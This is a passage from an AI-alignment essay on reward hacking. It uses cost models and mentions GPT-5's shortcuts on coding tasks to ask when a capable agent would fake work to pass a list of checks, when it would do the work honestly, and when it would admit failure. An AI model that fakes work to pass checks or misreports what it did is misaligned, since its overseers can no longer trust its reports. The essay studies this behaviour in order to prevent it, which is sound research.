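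Many training methods already apply a similar penalty, but they measure how far a model moves from its starting behavior rather than from a set of approved examples. In the earlier robot hand calculation, training more than doubled the share of hovers despite a fairly strong penalty, because the penalty preserved the starting behavior, which included hovering. A set of approved grasps would contain no hovers if someone had checked each grasp from the side.

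### Whether a list of checks can ever be enough

A capable optimizer might satisfy any fixed list of checks without doing the work, because it looks for the easiest outcome that passes. Each new check rules out some fakes, but the optimizer then moves on to the next easiest. Yudkowsky calls a version of this worry the "Nearest Unblocked" problem, in which a solution that designers suppressed during training may come back in a slightly different form once the AI is more capable.

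The usual reply is that a check only has to make faking harder than doing the work. If the object on the pedestal has to look right from every side, weigh the right amount, taste right and contain seeds that grow, something other than a strawberry might pass, but making it would take a laboratory, while a real strawberry costs very little. Engineers who test face recognition already think this way. ISO/IEC defines "attack potential" in terms of an attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation, and evaluators rate a successful fake by the effort and expertise it took.

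I find this reply convincing for strawberries but much less so for difficult work. If honest work costs 60 and the other numbers stay the same, faking still costs less, at 51 in total, even when an inspector catches every fake. Research and large software projects are closer to this case, and they are also the work people most want to delegate.

A fake that takes great effort the first time may take almost none to repeat. Suppose a method of faking takes 100 units of effort to develop and 1 for each use, while honest work takes 10 each time. Without inspection, the fake takes less total effort from the twelfth use onward. Replacing some of the checks before then would force the agent to start again, which is a good reason not to keep the list fixed. Better tools can also reduce the development effort, so a margin that was safe for one model may not be safe for the next.

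Designers can also let the agent admit failure instead of faking. Suppose admitting failure carries a penalty of 12, slightly more than the effort of 10 that ordinary honest work requires. The agent will still do ordinary work. When the work requires an effort of 60 or is impossible, faking is better for the agent than admitting failure only if the chance of inspection is below 11/50, or 22%. This fits the result on the conflicting coding tasks, where GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts once it could stop and ask for a person.
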